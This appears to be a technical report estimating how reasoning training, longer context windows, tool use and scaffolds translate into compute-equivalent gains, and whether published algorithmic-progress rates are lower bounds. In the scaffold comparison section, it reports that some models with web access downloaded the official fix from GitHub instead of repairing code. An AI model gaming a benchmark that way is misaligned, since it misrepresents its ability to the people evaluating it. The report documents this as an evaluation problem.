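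OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original version, which raises the worry that its models trained on them. GPT-5.4 Pro's results show no sign of this. Epoch AI found that the model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had access to and 55% of the rest.

Nobody can turn this rise into a compute-equivalent gain for reasoning training. GPT-4.1 scored zero, so there is no curve to extend. The models in the table also differ in much more than reasoning training. OpenAI credits Astra to work on pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, and every model could run Python code during the test. The thinking budget changed too. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI raised the token limit tenfold in November 2025 after models kept running into it.

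There is better evidence that longer thinking could not have produced the rise without better training. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reports 32 runs of GPT-5 on the easier tiers. Together, the runs solved 46% of the problems, including only one that no other run by any model had solved. GPT-5.4 Pro later scored 50% on those tiers. Repeated attempts are only one way to use test-time compute, but the result fits Epoch AI's view that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks that no amount of test-time compute had made possible before.

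By October 2026, OpenAI was using its models on unsolved problems. It tried about 4,000 and released results on 372, 63% of them full solutions, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026). Leech, Fraser and Grietzer estimate very roughly that each result took between 1 million and 20 million tokens, or $100 to $1,000.

Extra thinking still helps Astra, but at a much higher cost. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave several systems ten problems whose solutions were known to be short. Astra solved seven of them for $36. ProofCouncil, an academic system built on Astra that uses far more compute, solved nine for $1,888, about 52 times as much.

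## How much training compute is a longer context window worth?

A model with an 8,000-token context window cannot read a 100,000-token report in one go, even with a hundred times more training compute. On questions that need the whole report in view, the compute-equivalent gain from a longer window is therefore undefined. On the short texts that researchers use to measure algorithmic progress, the gain is about 1 or slightly less, which means a longer window saves no training compute. But a model with a short window can often manage by reading a long text in pieces, which takes extra compute when the model is used, not when it is trained.

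### The memory behind every token

In the attention calculation, each layer of a Transformer turns every token into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. To process token $i$, the layer compares its query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of every token up to that point, converts the matches into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the values $v_j$:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{\,q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d}}}$$

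Here $d$ is the length of a key. A layer runs many of these comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, and each head uses its own share of the numbers.

A token's key and value stay the same once the model has read it, so the software stores them and reuses them for every new token the model writes. Engineers call this store the key-value memory, or KV cache. Take a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which means that each layer represents a token with 8,192 numbers. Each layer stores that many numbers for the keys and as many again for the values. At 2 bytes a number, the memory for one token is

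$$80 \times 2 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 2.6 \text{ MB}$$

A window of 131,072 tokens takes up about 340 GB of key-value memory. Nvidia's H100 chip holds 80 GB, so one user's text would fill more than four chips, before counting the model's parameters. Gundlach describes key-value memory and chip memory as the fundamental limits on running models at scale.

### Making long windows practical

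One way to save memory is to have heads share keys and values. In multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, all the heads in a layer use the same set. In grouped-query attention, each group of heads has its own set. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek uses, stores one compressed list for each token and rebuilds the keys and values from it. For the model above, with 64 heads and an assumed compressed list of 512 numbers, the memory comes to:

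| Method | Numbers stored per token in each layer | Memory for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values for every head | 16,384 | 340 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, groups of eight heads | 2,048 | 43 GB |
| Multi-head latent attention | 512 | 11 GB |
| Multi-query attention | 256 | 5 GB |

Multi-query attention saves the most memory but makes the model slightly worse. Sanderson and colleagues summarise the original experiments, in which a translation model's perplexity rose from 1.424 to 1.439 while its translation score barely changed. The time to generate each token fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Byrnes writes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, without giving figures, that the grouped and latent versions recovered most of the lost quality and kept memory use low. Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that Meta's Llama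 models moved from standard to grouped-query attention.

FlashAttention speeds up attention by moving less data. It also avoids storing the full table of weights $w_{ij}$, which has a row and a column for each token. At 131,072 tokens the table has about 17 billion entries, or 34 GB for every head. FlashAttention calculates it in blocks small enough for the chip's fastest memory. The result is the same apart from rounding, so quality does not suffer. Sanderson and colleagues report that FlashAttention allowed texts about four times longer.

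Position-extension methods reduce the amount of training on long text that a model needs. Many models mark a token's position by rotating its query and key through an angle that grows with the position, so the match between two tokens depends on how far apart they are. Training only on short texts doesn't expose a model to the angles that correspond to long distances. YaRN rescales the rotations so that such a model gives sensible results at longer distances, and a little further training on long texts completes the extension. A commenter on Byrnes's post cites an extension from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens in 2,000 training steps. The loss in quality is harder to quantify, because a model can accept a long text and still use it badly.

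### What a test of training loss can register

Sanderson and colleagues also tried multi-query attention in their small GPT-2-based language models. The compute-equivalent gain was 0.67× at about 50 million parameters and 0.93× at about 110 million, so the method appeared to be harmful, but less so in the larger model.

The second figure is inconsistent with the reported losses. The larger model reached a loss of 3.535 with multi-query attention and 3.542 without it. By the paper's definition, a method has a gain of at least 1 if it reaches the plain model's final loss within the run, as multi-query attention did here.

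Even a perfect version of this experiment could not have shown the method's main benefit. During training, a model processes a whole passage at once and does not need a stored key-value memory. The memory matters when the model writes text one token at a time, especially after a long input. GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens, and the key-value memory for that many would take under 3 GB even in the 80-layer model above. Sanderson and colleagues recognise that the benefit lies in running the model, and Josephson, who co-wrote the study, lists the reliance on pre-training loss among its limitations.

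Other fixed-capability measures also miss the value of a longer context window. Ho and colleagues' estimate uses perplexity on datasets such as WikiText, whose Wikipedia articles are typically a few thousand words long. A question on GPQA Diamond is about a paragraph long. The NanoGPT speedrun that Gundlach analysed fixes both the target loss and the approximate size of the model, so a contestant gets no credit for a model that could also process a novel-length text.

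Byrnes doubts that long-context methods account for a factor of 100 or more in the compute multipliers Amodei describes, but he found no way to determine the number and gives no figure. In the comments, an author of Gundlach and colleagues' 2025 study replied that long-context methods are important but "explicitly outside of the scope" of their paper, in which they try to explain Epoch AI's estimate for 2012 to 2023.

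Byrnes was puzzled that the study accounts for all of Epoch AI's estimated progress without counting long-context methods, which he expected to explain part of it. He suspects small inaccuracies elsewhere in the accounting. Another possible explanation is that the test texts are short. If a longer window hardly changes perplexity on a Wikipedia article, long-context methods contributed almost nothing to Epoch AI's estimate.

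### From 8,000 tokens to ten million

In June 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 had a window of 8,000 tokens. Llama 4 Scout, which Meta released in April 2025, had one of 10 million. Epoch AI estimates that the longest windows grew about 30-fold a year from mid-2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 10× to 50×.

The best-known early demonstration came from Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5. Google gave the model a grammar book, a dictionary and several hundred translated sentences for Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Pre-training on more web text would have helped little, because the web contains almost no Kalamang.

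The size of a window is only an upper limit on how much input a model can use. Epoch AI therefore also estimated the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%, averaged over a test of understanding stories and a test of finding a particular passage in a long conversation.

| Model | Date | Window (tokens) | Length at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | September 2024 | 2 million | 6,900 |
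| o1 | December 2024 | 200,000 | 19,600 |
| Llama 4 Scout | April 2025 | 10 million | 460 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 200,000 | 126,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 1 million | 877,000 |

Usable length for the top models rose more than 250-fold in nine months, faster than context windows grew, but the individual figures are rough. Two listings of the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro give 123,000 and 13,600 tokens, a ninefold difference, and the largest values are extrapolations because the story test stops at 192,000 tokens. On a harder version of the conversation test, with seven similar passages as decoys, even the June version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 80% only at 8,000 tokens.

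Pre-training compute does not seem to explain much of the growth. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI likely trained with more compute than o1, reached 80% accuracy at about 6,700 tokens, a third of the length at which o1 did.

### Accuracy deep in the window

Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested whether length alone makes models less reliable by hiding one sentence in a long text, asking a question about it, and changing only the amount of irrelevant text around it. All 18 models became less reliable as the text grew, and more so when the question was less similar in meaning to the hidden sentence. Adding a similar but wrong sentence reduced reliability further. Chroma works on retrieval, the main alternative to long windows, so it has an interest in this result, but other groups have found the same decline.

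The decline is steeper when the answer depends on most of the text. In the *Oolong* (2025) benchmark, models classify and count items spread through the whole input. Between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, both well within the models' context windows, GPT-5's score fell from 86 to 46 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 91 to 62.

Newer models do better on long inputs, but unevenly. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on inputs from 8,000 to a million tokens. Average scores were 24% lower over the full range than over inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5%. GPT-5.2 kept a score of 98 for learning from examples in its input, but its score for finding passages fell from 88 to 47. For models with shorter windows, the testers cut out the middle of the input, so part of the average loss reflects the missing text.

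*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani et al., 2026) found that by October 2026 the leading models scored close to the maximum on tests of finding a fact in a text of 512,000 tokens. It also tested them on tasks that need the entire input, either to keep track of a changing state, such as which cup hides a ball after thousands of swaps, or to learn a pattern from many observations, such as a chess player's style. On the cup-swapping test and two others like it, the leading models often did no better than simple guessing strategies.

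More thinking did not solve the problem. In a separate test of thinking models, raising the extra budget from 8,000 to 16,000 tokens sometimes improved scores, which then levelled off. The newest OpenAI models in the study were from the GPT-5.6 family, a generation before GPT-6 Astra. Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code, which would make cup-swapping trivial.

### Reading in pieces

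Any claim that the value of a long context window cannot be converted into compute has to be tested against methods that work without one. The simplest is to store the document as a file and have the model look up the parts it needs, which is a form of retrieval. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on seven benchmarks with inputs of up to about two million words. The models could search and read the files with ordinary command-line tools. When their working text grew too long, they summarized it and started afresh from the summary.

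Compared with giving the model the full input, this changed Claude Opus 4.5's scores by between −0.4 and +40 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol's by between +1 and +31. Some of Opus 4.5's gain probably comes from inputs that did not fit in its 200,000-token window. That explanation works less well for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose window holds about a million tokens. Most runs needed no summary, because the models found what they needed after reading a small part of the document.

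Short windows are also cheaper to run. Belcak and colleagues measured how much text three open-weight models could produce on the same chips. Each generated token cost 3.6 to 7 times more with a 256,000-token window than with a 16,000-token one.

Summarising alone fails when nearly every line matters, because a summary has to leave things out. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) compared several methods using GPT-5. The paper's own method stores the text as a variable in a programming environment, where the model can write code that splits up the text and calls a smaller model on each piece.

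| Method | Research questions over 1,000 documents (6–11 million tokens) | Counting items (131,000 tokens) | Comparing pairs of items (32,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full input | 0 | 44 | 0.1 |
| Keyword retrieval | 51 | 38 | 25 |
| Summarising in pieces | 71 | 46 | 0.1 |
| Recursive calls | 91 | 56 | 58 |

GPT-5 scored zero with the full input in the first column because the text exceeds its 272,000-token input limit. In the last column, the text fills only about an eighth of that limit. GPT-5 failed there because it could not do the work in one pass, and a longer window would not have helped. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports a similar ranking on counting tasks of up to 4 million tokens, where GPT-5 scored 59% with the full input, 64% with recursive calls and 72% as a coding agent.

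For many tasks, then, test-time compute rather than training compute can substitute for a long window, and the amount needed depends on the task. Suppose a model can hold only two pieces of 16,384 tokens at once and has a text of 64 pieces, or about a million tokens. If it can deal with each piece separately, it reads the text once. If it has to compare every piece with every other, it reads 2,016 pairs, or about 66 million tokens. Belcak and colleagues accept that some tasks may still benefit from a long window. Learning a chess player's style from hundreds of games could be one of them, since each game carries only a little evidence and a summary could easily lose it.

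The models Belcak and colleagues tested are also good at using tools to search files, write code and keep useful notes, largely thanks to training that GPT-4 didn't have in 2023. Their experiments show that a 2026 model can manage with a short window, but not that a 2023 model could have matched it with more pre-training.

Fine-tuning on the document is the least tested alternative, and neither Belcak and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues include it. It would put the information into the model's parameters, so the document would no longer have to fit in the window. Training on a token is usually estimated to take about three times as many operations as reading it, so ten passes over a document would take about as many operations as reading it 30 times. The developer would have to repeat this for every new document and keep a separate set of adjusted parameters for each. That might be worthwhile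 for a company handbook that thousands of employees ask about, but hardly for a contract that someone needs to check once.

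## How much training compute is tool use worth?

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues estimated that tools such as a calculator and a search engine could improve performance on some tests as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute. Tools now add between 4 and 11 percentage points to the scores of leading models on Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 expert-written questions in many fields. For many tasks that people give to AI agents, such as repairing software, tool use has no compute equivalent because a model without tools cannot attempt them.

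### How a model calls a tool

A language model can only write text, so to use a calculator it writes a request in an agreed format that names the tool and gives the input. The software running the model pauses it, runs the calculator and adds the result to the model's context before the model continues writing. For example, if 400 of 1,400 people passed a test, the model can request 400 divided by 1,400, receive 0.29, and write that 29% passed.

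Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) taught a 6.7-billion-parameter model, *Toolformer*, to use tools with very little human help. They showed the model a few examples of each tool and had it insert possible tool requests into ordinary web text. They ran the requests, kept only those whose results made the next words easier to predict, and fine-tuned the model on the resulting text. The method was inefficient for some tools, with more than a million documents producing only a few thousand useful calculator requests.

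Newer methods use reinforcement learning and let the model use tools while it attempts each problem. A model that has never used a tool makes few useful requests to learn from, so *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) puts worked examples in the model's prompt during training. The method also excludes the tool's output from the training loss because the model did not write that text.

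The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, determines which tools the model can use, how it receives their results and which content is removed when the context window fills up. Some scaffolds also organise the work, for example by having the model write several solutions and test them.

### The conversions from 2023

Davidson and colleagues converted the gains from four such systems into training compute:

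| System | What it adds | Test | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Calculator, calendar, search, translation and question answering | Facts, arithmetic and dates | More than 20× |
| WebGPT | Web browser | Long answers to questions | More than 13× |
| RETRO | Look-up of similar passages | Predicting Wikipedia text | More than 43× |
| LATS | Repeated attempts, with feedback | HumanEval (short programming problems) | More than 10× |

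The Toolformer figure is a lower bound, estimated with the shortcut of comparing a small model that uses tools with a larger one that doesn't. The larger model, GPT-3, has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much compute to train as Toolformer. Toolformer scored 40.4% on ASDiv, a set of arithmetic word problems, and GPT-3 scored 14.0%. On questions about dates, Toolformer scored 27.3% and GPT-3 0.8%. But GPT-3 did better on general-knowledge questions, and a translation tool didn't consistently improve Toolformer's scores on questions in other languages.

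The bound of 20× is less informative than it looks, because size did little for arithmetic. GPT-J, Toolformer's base model, scored 7.5% on ASDiv, while a model with about seven times its training compute scored 6.0%. Toolformer scored 14.8% with its tools switched off, which is also above GPT-3's score, so the same shortcut would give it a gain of more than 20× even without tools. On factual questions, Toolformer got most of its answers from a second language model, and the conversion omits that model's training compute.

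The 13× for WebGPT measures the value of more training in using a browser, not the value of access to one. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on recordings of people answering questions with a browser, and using eight times as many recordings helped more than increasing the model's size from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues also report a gain of more than 220× on a test of truthfulness, but that system chose the best of several answers as well.

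RETRO, a DeepMind method from 2021, searches a database for passages similar to the text the model is predicting. With this help, a 172-million-parameter model predicted Wikipedia text better than a plain model with 7.5 billion parameters. Davidson and colleagues estimate that RETRO improves performance as much as 8× to 17× more training compute would on general web text, but they found almost no gain on two other datasets. Adding the search took less than 3.3% of the pre-training compute and raised the running cost by less than 10%.

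LATS has a model write several versions of a program, test them and build on the promising ones. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt, even though GPT-4 probably took about ten times as much compute to train. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. LATS used about 80 times as much compute per problem as GPT-3.5 with a basic prompt, because it can try five versions in each of eight rounds and calls the model twice for each version.

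### What more training could replace

A tool can let a model calculate exactly, get information it lacks, or act in the world. Extra training compute can replace only some of these.

A model can be trained to add long numbers without a calculator by writing out the steps of the short rule people use, though the longer answers make it more expensive to run. A theorem in *T1* (2025) states that a program learning to check sums without a calculator must memorise an amount of information that grows with the cube of the largest number, while a program with a calculator need memorise none. On that bound, numbers 100 times larger require a million times as much memory. But the bound seems to treat each sum as a separate fact, and a model that follows the rule doesn't need to memorise each sum.

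*Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a tool's benefit a model can keep without the tool after training with it. The tools processed images, for example by reading small text or enlarging a region. The researchers used questions that a model got wrong alone but right when it saw the tool's output, and grouped them by whether the needed detail survives in the compressed image that the model receives. They then trained one copy of the model with tools and another without, and tested both with no tools. Where the detail survives, up to 19% of the questions could be answered only by the tool-trained copy. Where compression had removed it, the share was about 2%, no more than noise.

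Giving the model a sharper image made those lost details nearly as easy to learn as the rest. Cui and colleagues also trained a model to predict the tools' outputs directly, which let it beat most of the tool-using models in their comparison without using tools itself, at 3.6 times the speed.

Information is harder to replace because a model has to store each fact in its parameters. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 93 open-weight models on about 1,300 questions, many of them about obscure people and places. The share of correct answers rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and newer models did no better than older ones of the same size. The algorithmic progress that lets a small new model match a large old one on reasoning tests therefore doesn't seem to help models recall rare facts.

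A larger model can replace a search engine for facts that appear somewhere in its training text, but this takes a very large amount of compute. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, estimated that models of the time would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to answer questions on rarely mentioned subjects competitively. No amount of compute lets a model answer questions about yesterday's news or a company's private files without new data. However, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that look-up depends on the quality of the search and often makes answers worse when the model could already answer correctly.

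Training cannot replace the ability to act. A model can write an email, but some program has to send it. Davidson and colleagues describe a system in which GPT-4 plans chemical syntheses and operates laboratory equipment. A larger model with no connection to the equipment could only describe the steps. Similarly, *What Are Tools Anyway?* (2024) points out that in benchmarks built around particular tools, the no-tool baselines lack something the task requires, so the benchmark design produces a large gap in scores.

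Many tools combine these functions. A coding agent with a terminal can calculate exactly by running programs, read error messages that could not have been in its training data, and change files.

### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is one of the few tests on which developers report scores for the same model with and without tools. R&D World (2026) compiled the figures for GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 from the developers' documents. Vellum, a software company, reproduces Anthropic's figures for the other three models.

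| Model | No tools | With tools | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.4% | 52.2% | 10.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.8% | 57.9% | 8.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56.6% | 63.6% | 7.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 57.8% | 63.8% | 6.0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.9% | 65.0% | 4.1 |

Tools tend to add less to models that do better alone, perhaps partly because stronger models already know or can work out what the tools would have supplied.

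No published scaling curve exists for converting these gains into training compute. If each tenfold increase in training compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by four, as in the earlier worked example, tools would be worth about a 2.1× increase in training compute for GPT-5.5 and 1.3× for Fable 5.1.

Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, describes the exam's questions as ones that a quick internet search cannot answer. *Humanity’s Last Exam*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, reports that in the run with tools the model could search the web, open pages and run code. It could work through up to 3 million tokens by condensing its context every 50,000. Anthropic blocked websites known to discuss the exam and marked an answer wrong if the model had found it on such a site.

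Improvements in the model can raise scores more than tools do. Without tools, Fable 5.1 scored 60.9%, 11.1 points above Opus 4.8. That gap is more than double the gain Fable 5.1 got from tools.

### The same model in different scaffolds

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults to repair. One scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model only a command line. Claude Code and OpenCode add special tools for files, long instructions and automatic summaries of earlier work. Liu and Han also reran models with nothing changed, to see how much scores move by chance. The table gives the average number of the 45 hardest tasks that four of the models solved, and the largest gap between two runs of the same model in the same scaffold:

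| Model | Claude Code | mini-SWE-agent | OpenCode | Largest gap between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 10.5 | 14 | 11 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 20.5 | 19 | 18 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 23.5 | 20.5 | 27 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36.3 | 37 | 38 | 1 |

Averaged over all seven models, the scaffolds scored within 1.5 points of one another. Changing the scaffold altered the outcome of about 13% of tasks, and so did rerunning the same scaffold. Some gaps on individual models were larger. For example, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but with another model it trailed by 8 to 9 points on the easier tasks.

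The models had no internet access in these runs. In early trials with web access, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the official repair from GitHub 71% of the time, so Liu and Han discarded the results. A score gained that way comes from using a tool, but it doesn't measure the ability to repair software.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a similar result for three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The choice of task explained 32% of the variation in success, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use than on success. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

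Other comparisons found much larger effects. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, and that switching scaffolds changed Kimi K2 Thinking's score on SWE-bench Verified by up to 15 points. Liu and Han note that nearly all such figures come from single runs, and that ten runs of the same set-up can differ by up to 6 points. Chance alone is unlikely to explain a 15-point difference, though. The older models may have needed more help, or the standard scaffold may have suited them badly.

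The effect also depends on the kind of task. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how similarly the same models rank under different scaffolds, with higher scores meaning more similar rankings. The score was 0.85 on a test of reproducing scientific results and 0.15 on a test of using websites, although the second estimate is very uncertain.

All of these scaffolds let the model run commands or act on a website, so the comparisons measure the value of extra software on top of that access. The access itself could be worth far more.

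### Who gets the credit

A tool helps only if the model can use it. Schick and colleagues repeated their training on models with 124 million to 6.7 billion parameters. Most of the tools made little difference below about 775 million parameters and brought large gains above that size. For the smallest models, the compute-equivalent gain of most of these tools would have been about 1, and the 20× measured at 6.7 billion parameters is weak evidence of the gain for a model a thousand times larger.

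Training with a tool can also improve a model's performance without it. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) studies models that can enlarge part of an image. It separately measures the wrong answers that using the tool corrects, the right answers that using it spoils, and changes in performance without the tool. Cui and colleagues report that more than 70% of the gain from training came from better performance without the tool.

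When tools and a better model together raise a score, there is no neutral way to divide the gain between them. Claude Opus 4.8 without tools scored 49.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, and Claude Fable 5.1 with tools scored 65.0%, a difference of 15.2 points. Adding the tools first credits them with 8.1 points and the better model with 7.1, while switching to the better model first credits it with 11.1 points and the tools with 4.1.

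Better models make some scaffolding unnecessary and other tools more useful. Anthropic reports that its earlier models needed a complex set of helper programs to play Pokémon, while Fable 5 finished the game using only screen images. But in another game, Slay the Spire, having a place to save notes improved Fable 5's results three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's.

### Narrow tools and general ones

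Davidson and colleagues caution that many of these gains are narrow. Teaching a model to use a calculator, for example, improves only its arithmetic. Toolformer's gain is also narrow. With its tools off, it predicted Wikipedia text slightly worse than the model it started from (a perplexity of 10.3 versus 9.9). Calling its gain "20× the compute" would mislead anyone who wanted a better model overall.

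The objection is weaker for a terminal, which can run any program the model can write. In Liu and Han's tests, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used mini-SWE-agent's single command-line tool to repair software, edit spreadsheets and analyse data. It passed about 82% of the easier repair tasks, 88% of the spreadsheet tasks and 74% of the data-analysis tasks, close to its results in the two larger scaffolds. Most of this breadth comes from the model's ability to program, and a terminal would have done little for GPT-2.

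A general tool still does not act like a general increase in compute, because it might add a few points on an exam but make the difference between zero and a high score on practical work. R&D World lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work, and 85.0% on OSWorld-Verified, which tests operating a desktop computer. A model that could not issue commands would fail both tests, no matter how much compute was used to train it.

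When a plain model cannot do a set of tasks, Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing two agent designs on those tasks. The resulting ratio would leave out the value of being able to act at all. Liu and Han's results suggest that, for current models repairing software, the ratio would often be close to 1.

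## Are the published rates of algorithmic progress lower bounds?

The most commonly quoted rate of algorithmic progress in language models is about 3× a year. Ho and colleagues derived it from the perplexity of models released between 2012 and 2023, so it leaves out reasoning training and tool use and barely reflects longer context windows. These omissions can make 3× look like a lower bound. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies it by 1.5× a year for better hardware and 2.5× for growing investment, then rounds the product, 11.25×, down to 10× as a conservative estimate of yearly growth in effective compute.

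The published rates are lower bounds only if they omit some progress, the omitted progress adds capability, and nothing in the rates overstates progress by as much as the omissions understate it. Whether these conditions hold depends on which rate someone quotes and what they want it to bound.

### Catching up and moving ahead

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) distinguishes catch-up progress from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the training compute needed to match an existing model. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best models that comes from better methods rather than more compute. Published rates nearly always describe catch-up progress, but people who call them lower bounds are often thinking of frontier progress.

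Cost reduction at fixed capability and progress on new capabilities are different quantities, so the rate of one isn't a lower bound on the rate of the other. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models AI systems that do AI research. Efficiency is how much research they produce per unit of compute on tasks they can already do, and capability is the share of research tasks they can do at all. If only efficiency improves, people still have to do the remaining tasks, which eventually limit the pace of research. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5× a year and measures capability growth separately.

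### What each rate includes

Ho and colleagues found that the pre-training compute needed to reach a given perplexity halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is 2.7× a year, with a range of 1.8× to 6.3×. So even for perplexity, 3× is a central estimate, and the true rate could be lower.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) starts from a measure of useful work instead. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or 3.3× a year. The paper found that when developers build larger models with the same method, ten times the training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. At that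 rate, a 3.3-fold rise in the horizon takes nearly 14 times the effective compute. Training compute grew 4× to 5× a year, which leaves a factor of about 3 a year for better methods.

Their more careful version of this calculation gives 3.5× a year, with a confidence interval from 1.9× to 37×. The estimate covers post-training, because METR tests models after that stage. The exchange rate is the weak point, since it comes from only two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5.

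MIRI's much higher figures come from the "lines on a graph" approach. The analysis uses the scores of models from 2023 to 2025 on an index of ten benchmarks compiled by Artificial Analysis. The compute required for a given score falls 16× a year on the median line, and about 60× a year in an average that gives more weight to the better-documented scores. The later models include reasoning models, tested at their longest thinking settings.

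*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) used a larger sample of 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. It fitted each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, to its training compute, developer and release period. Between the first and last periods, progress shared by all developers had the same effect on scores as multiplying training compute by 7.5, or about 3.5× a year measured between the periods' midpoints. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11-fold.

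Small experiments give lower rates. In *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han trained models with each year's standard public recipe and text collection from 2019 to 2025, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and compared their scores on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. Efficiency rose 1.57× a year from better recipes and text combined. Gundlach finds about 1.6× a year in the NanoGPT speedrun, where every contestant uses the same training text, or about 2.2× after a rough allowance for better data.

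In Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026, Anson Ho gave a best guess of 10× a year for algorithmic progress across all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×.

| Estimate | Performance held fixed | What the rate includes | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Perplexity | Pre-training methods and data | 2.7× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | Pre-training and post-training | 3.5× |
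| MIRI | Index of ten benchmarks | Pre-training, post-training and distillation | 16× to 60× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro score | Gains shared by all developers | About 3.5× |
| Patel and Han | Ten easy tests | Public recipes and text, at small scale | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | Loss of a small model | Methods only, at small scale | 1.6× |
| Anson Ho's guess | Capability in general | All training | 10× |

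*The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments might restrain advanced AI, reports estimates of "3× to 60× per year" for the fall in compute needed to reach a capability. The low end describes pre-training measured by perplexity, and the high end describes benchmark scores that also reflect reasoning training and distillation, so the range is not simply uncertainty about one number. Estimates that agree can also measure different things. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that three well-known estimates of 3× to 4× a year look like independent confirmation, although two concern the cost of training models and the third the cost of running them.

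### Counting reasoning training twice

Ho and colleagues' 3× rate covers only part of algorithmic progress, and the part it leaves out adds capability. Epoch AI estimates that early reasoning training alone brought a roughly tenfold gain.

It is harder to say how much higher the rate should be. The tenfold gain happened once, so turning it into a yearly rate means choosing a period. Spreading it over the six years from 2019 to 2025 multiplies the yearly rate by about 1.5, from 3× to about 4.4×. Assigning it all to the year o1 appeared raises that year's rate to 30×. The two factors also measure different things, since one is calculated at fixed perplexity and the other at fixed test scores.

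Separately measured gains may not multiply. Patel and Han found gains of 12× from better text and 3.7× from better recipes over six years, which would multiply to about 44×. Their joint estimate of 1.57× a year comes to only about 15× over the same period.

The same adjustment would be a mistake for rates based on benchmarks or time horizons. METR's trend runs into 2025, after the first reasoning models appeared, and reasoning training had already helped lengthen the horizons. Multiplying the 3.5× of Whitfill and colleagues by a further factor for reasoning would count that gain twice. MIRI's index and Ho's guess also include the gain from reasoning training.

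MIRI's rate is more likely to be too high than too low. It includes the benefit of post-training but mostly leaves out the compute used for it, because the compute figures generally cover only pre-training. It also leaves out the extra compute that reasoning models use to answer each question. Both omissions make recent models appear to need less compute than they do. The missing training compute probably matters little for most of these models, since their post-training likely took less than a tenth as much compute as their pre-training. It will matter more as developers use more compute for reinforcement learning.

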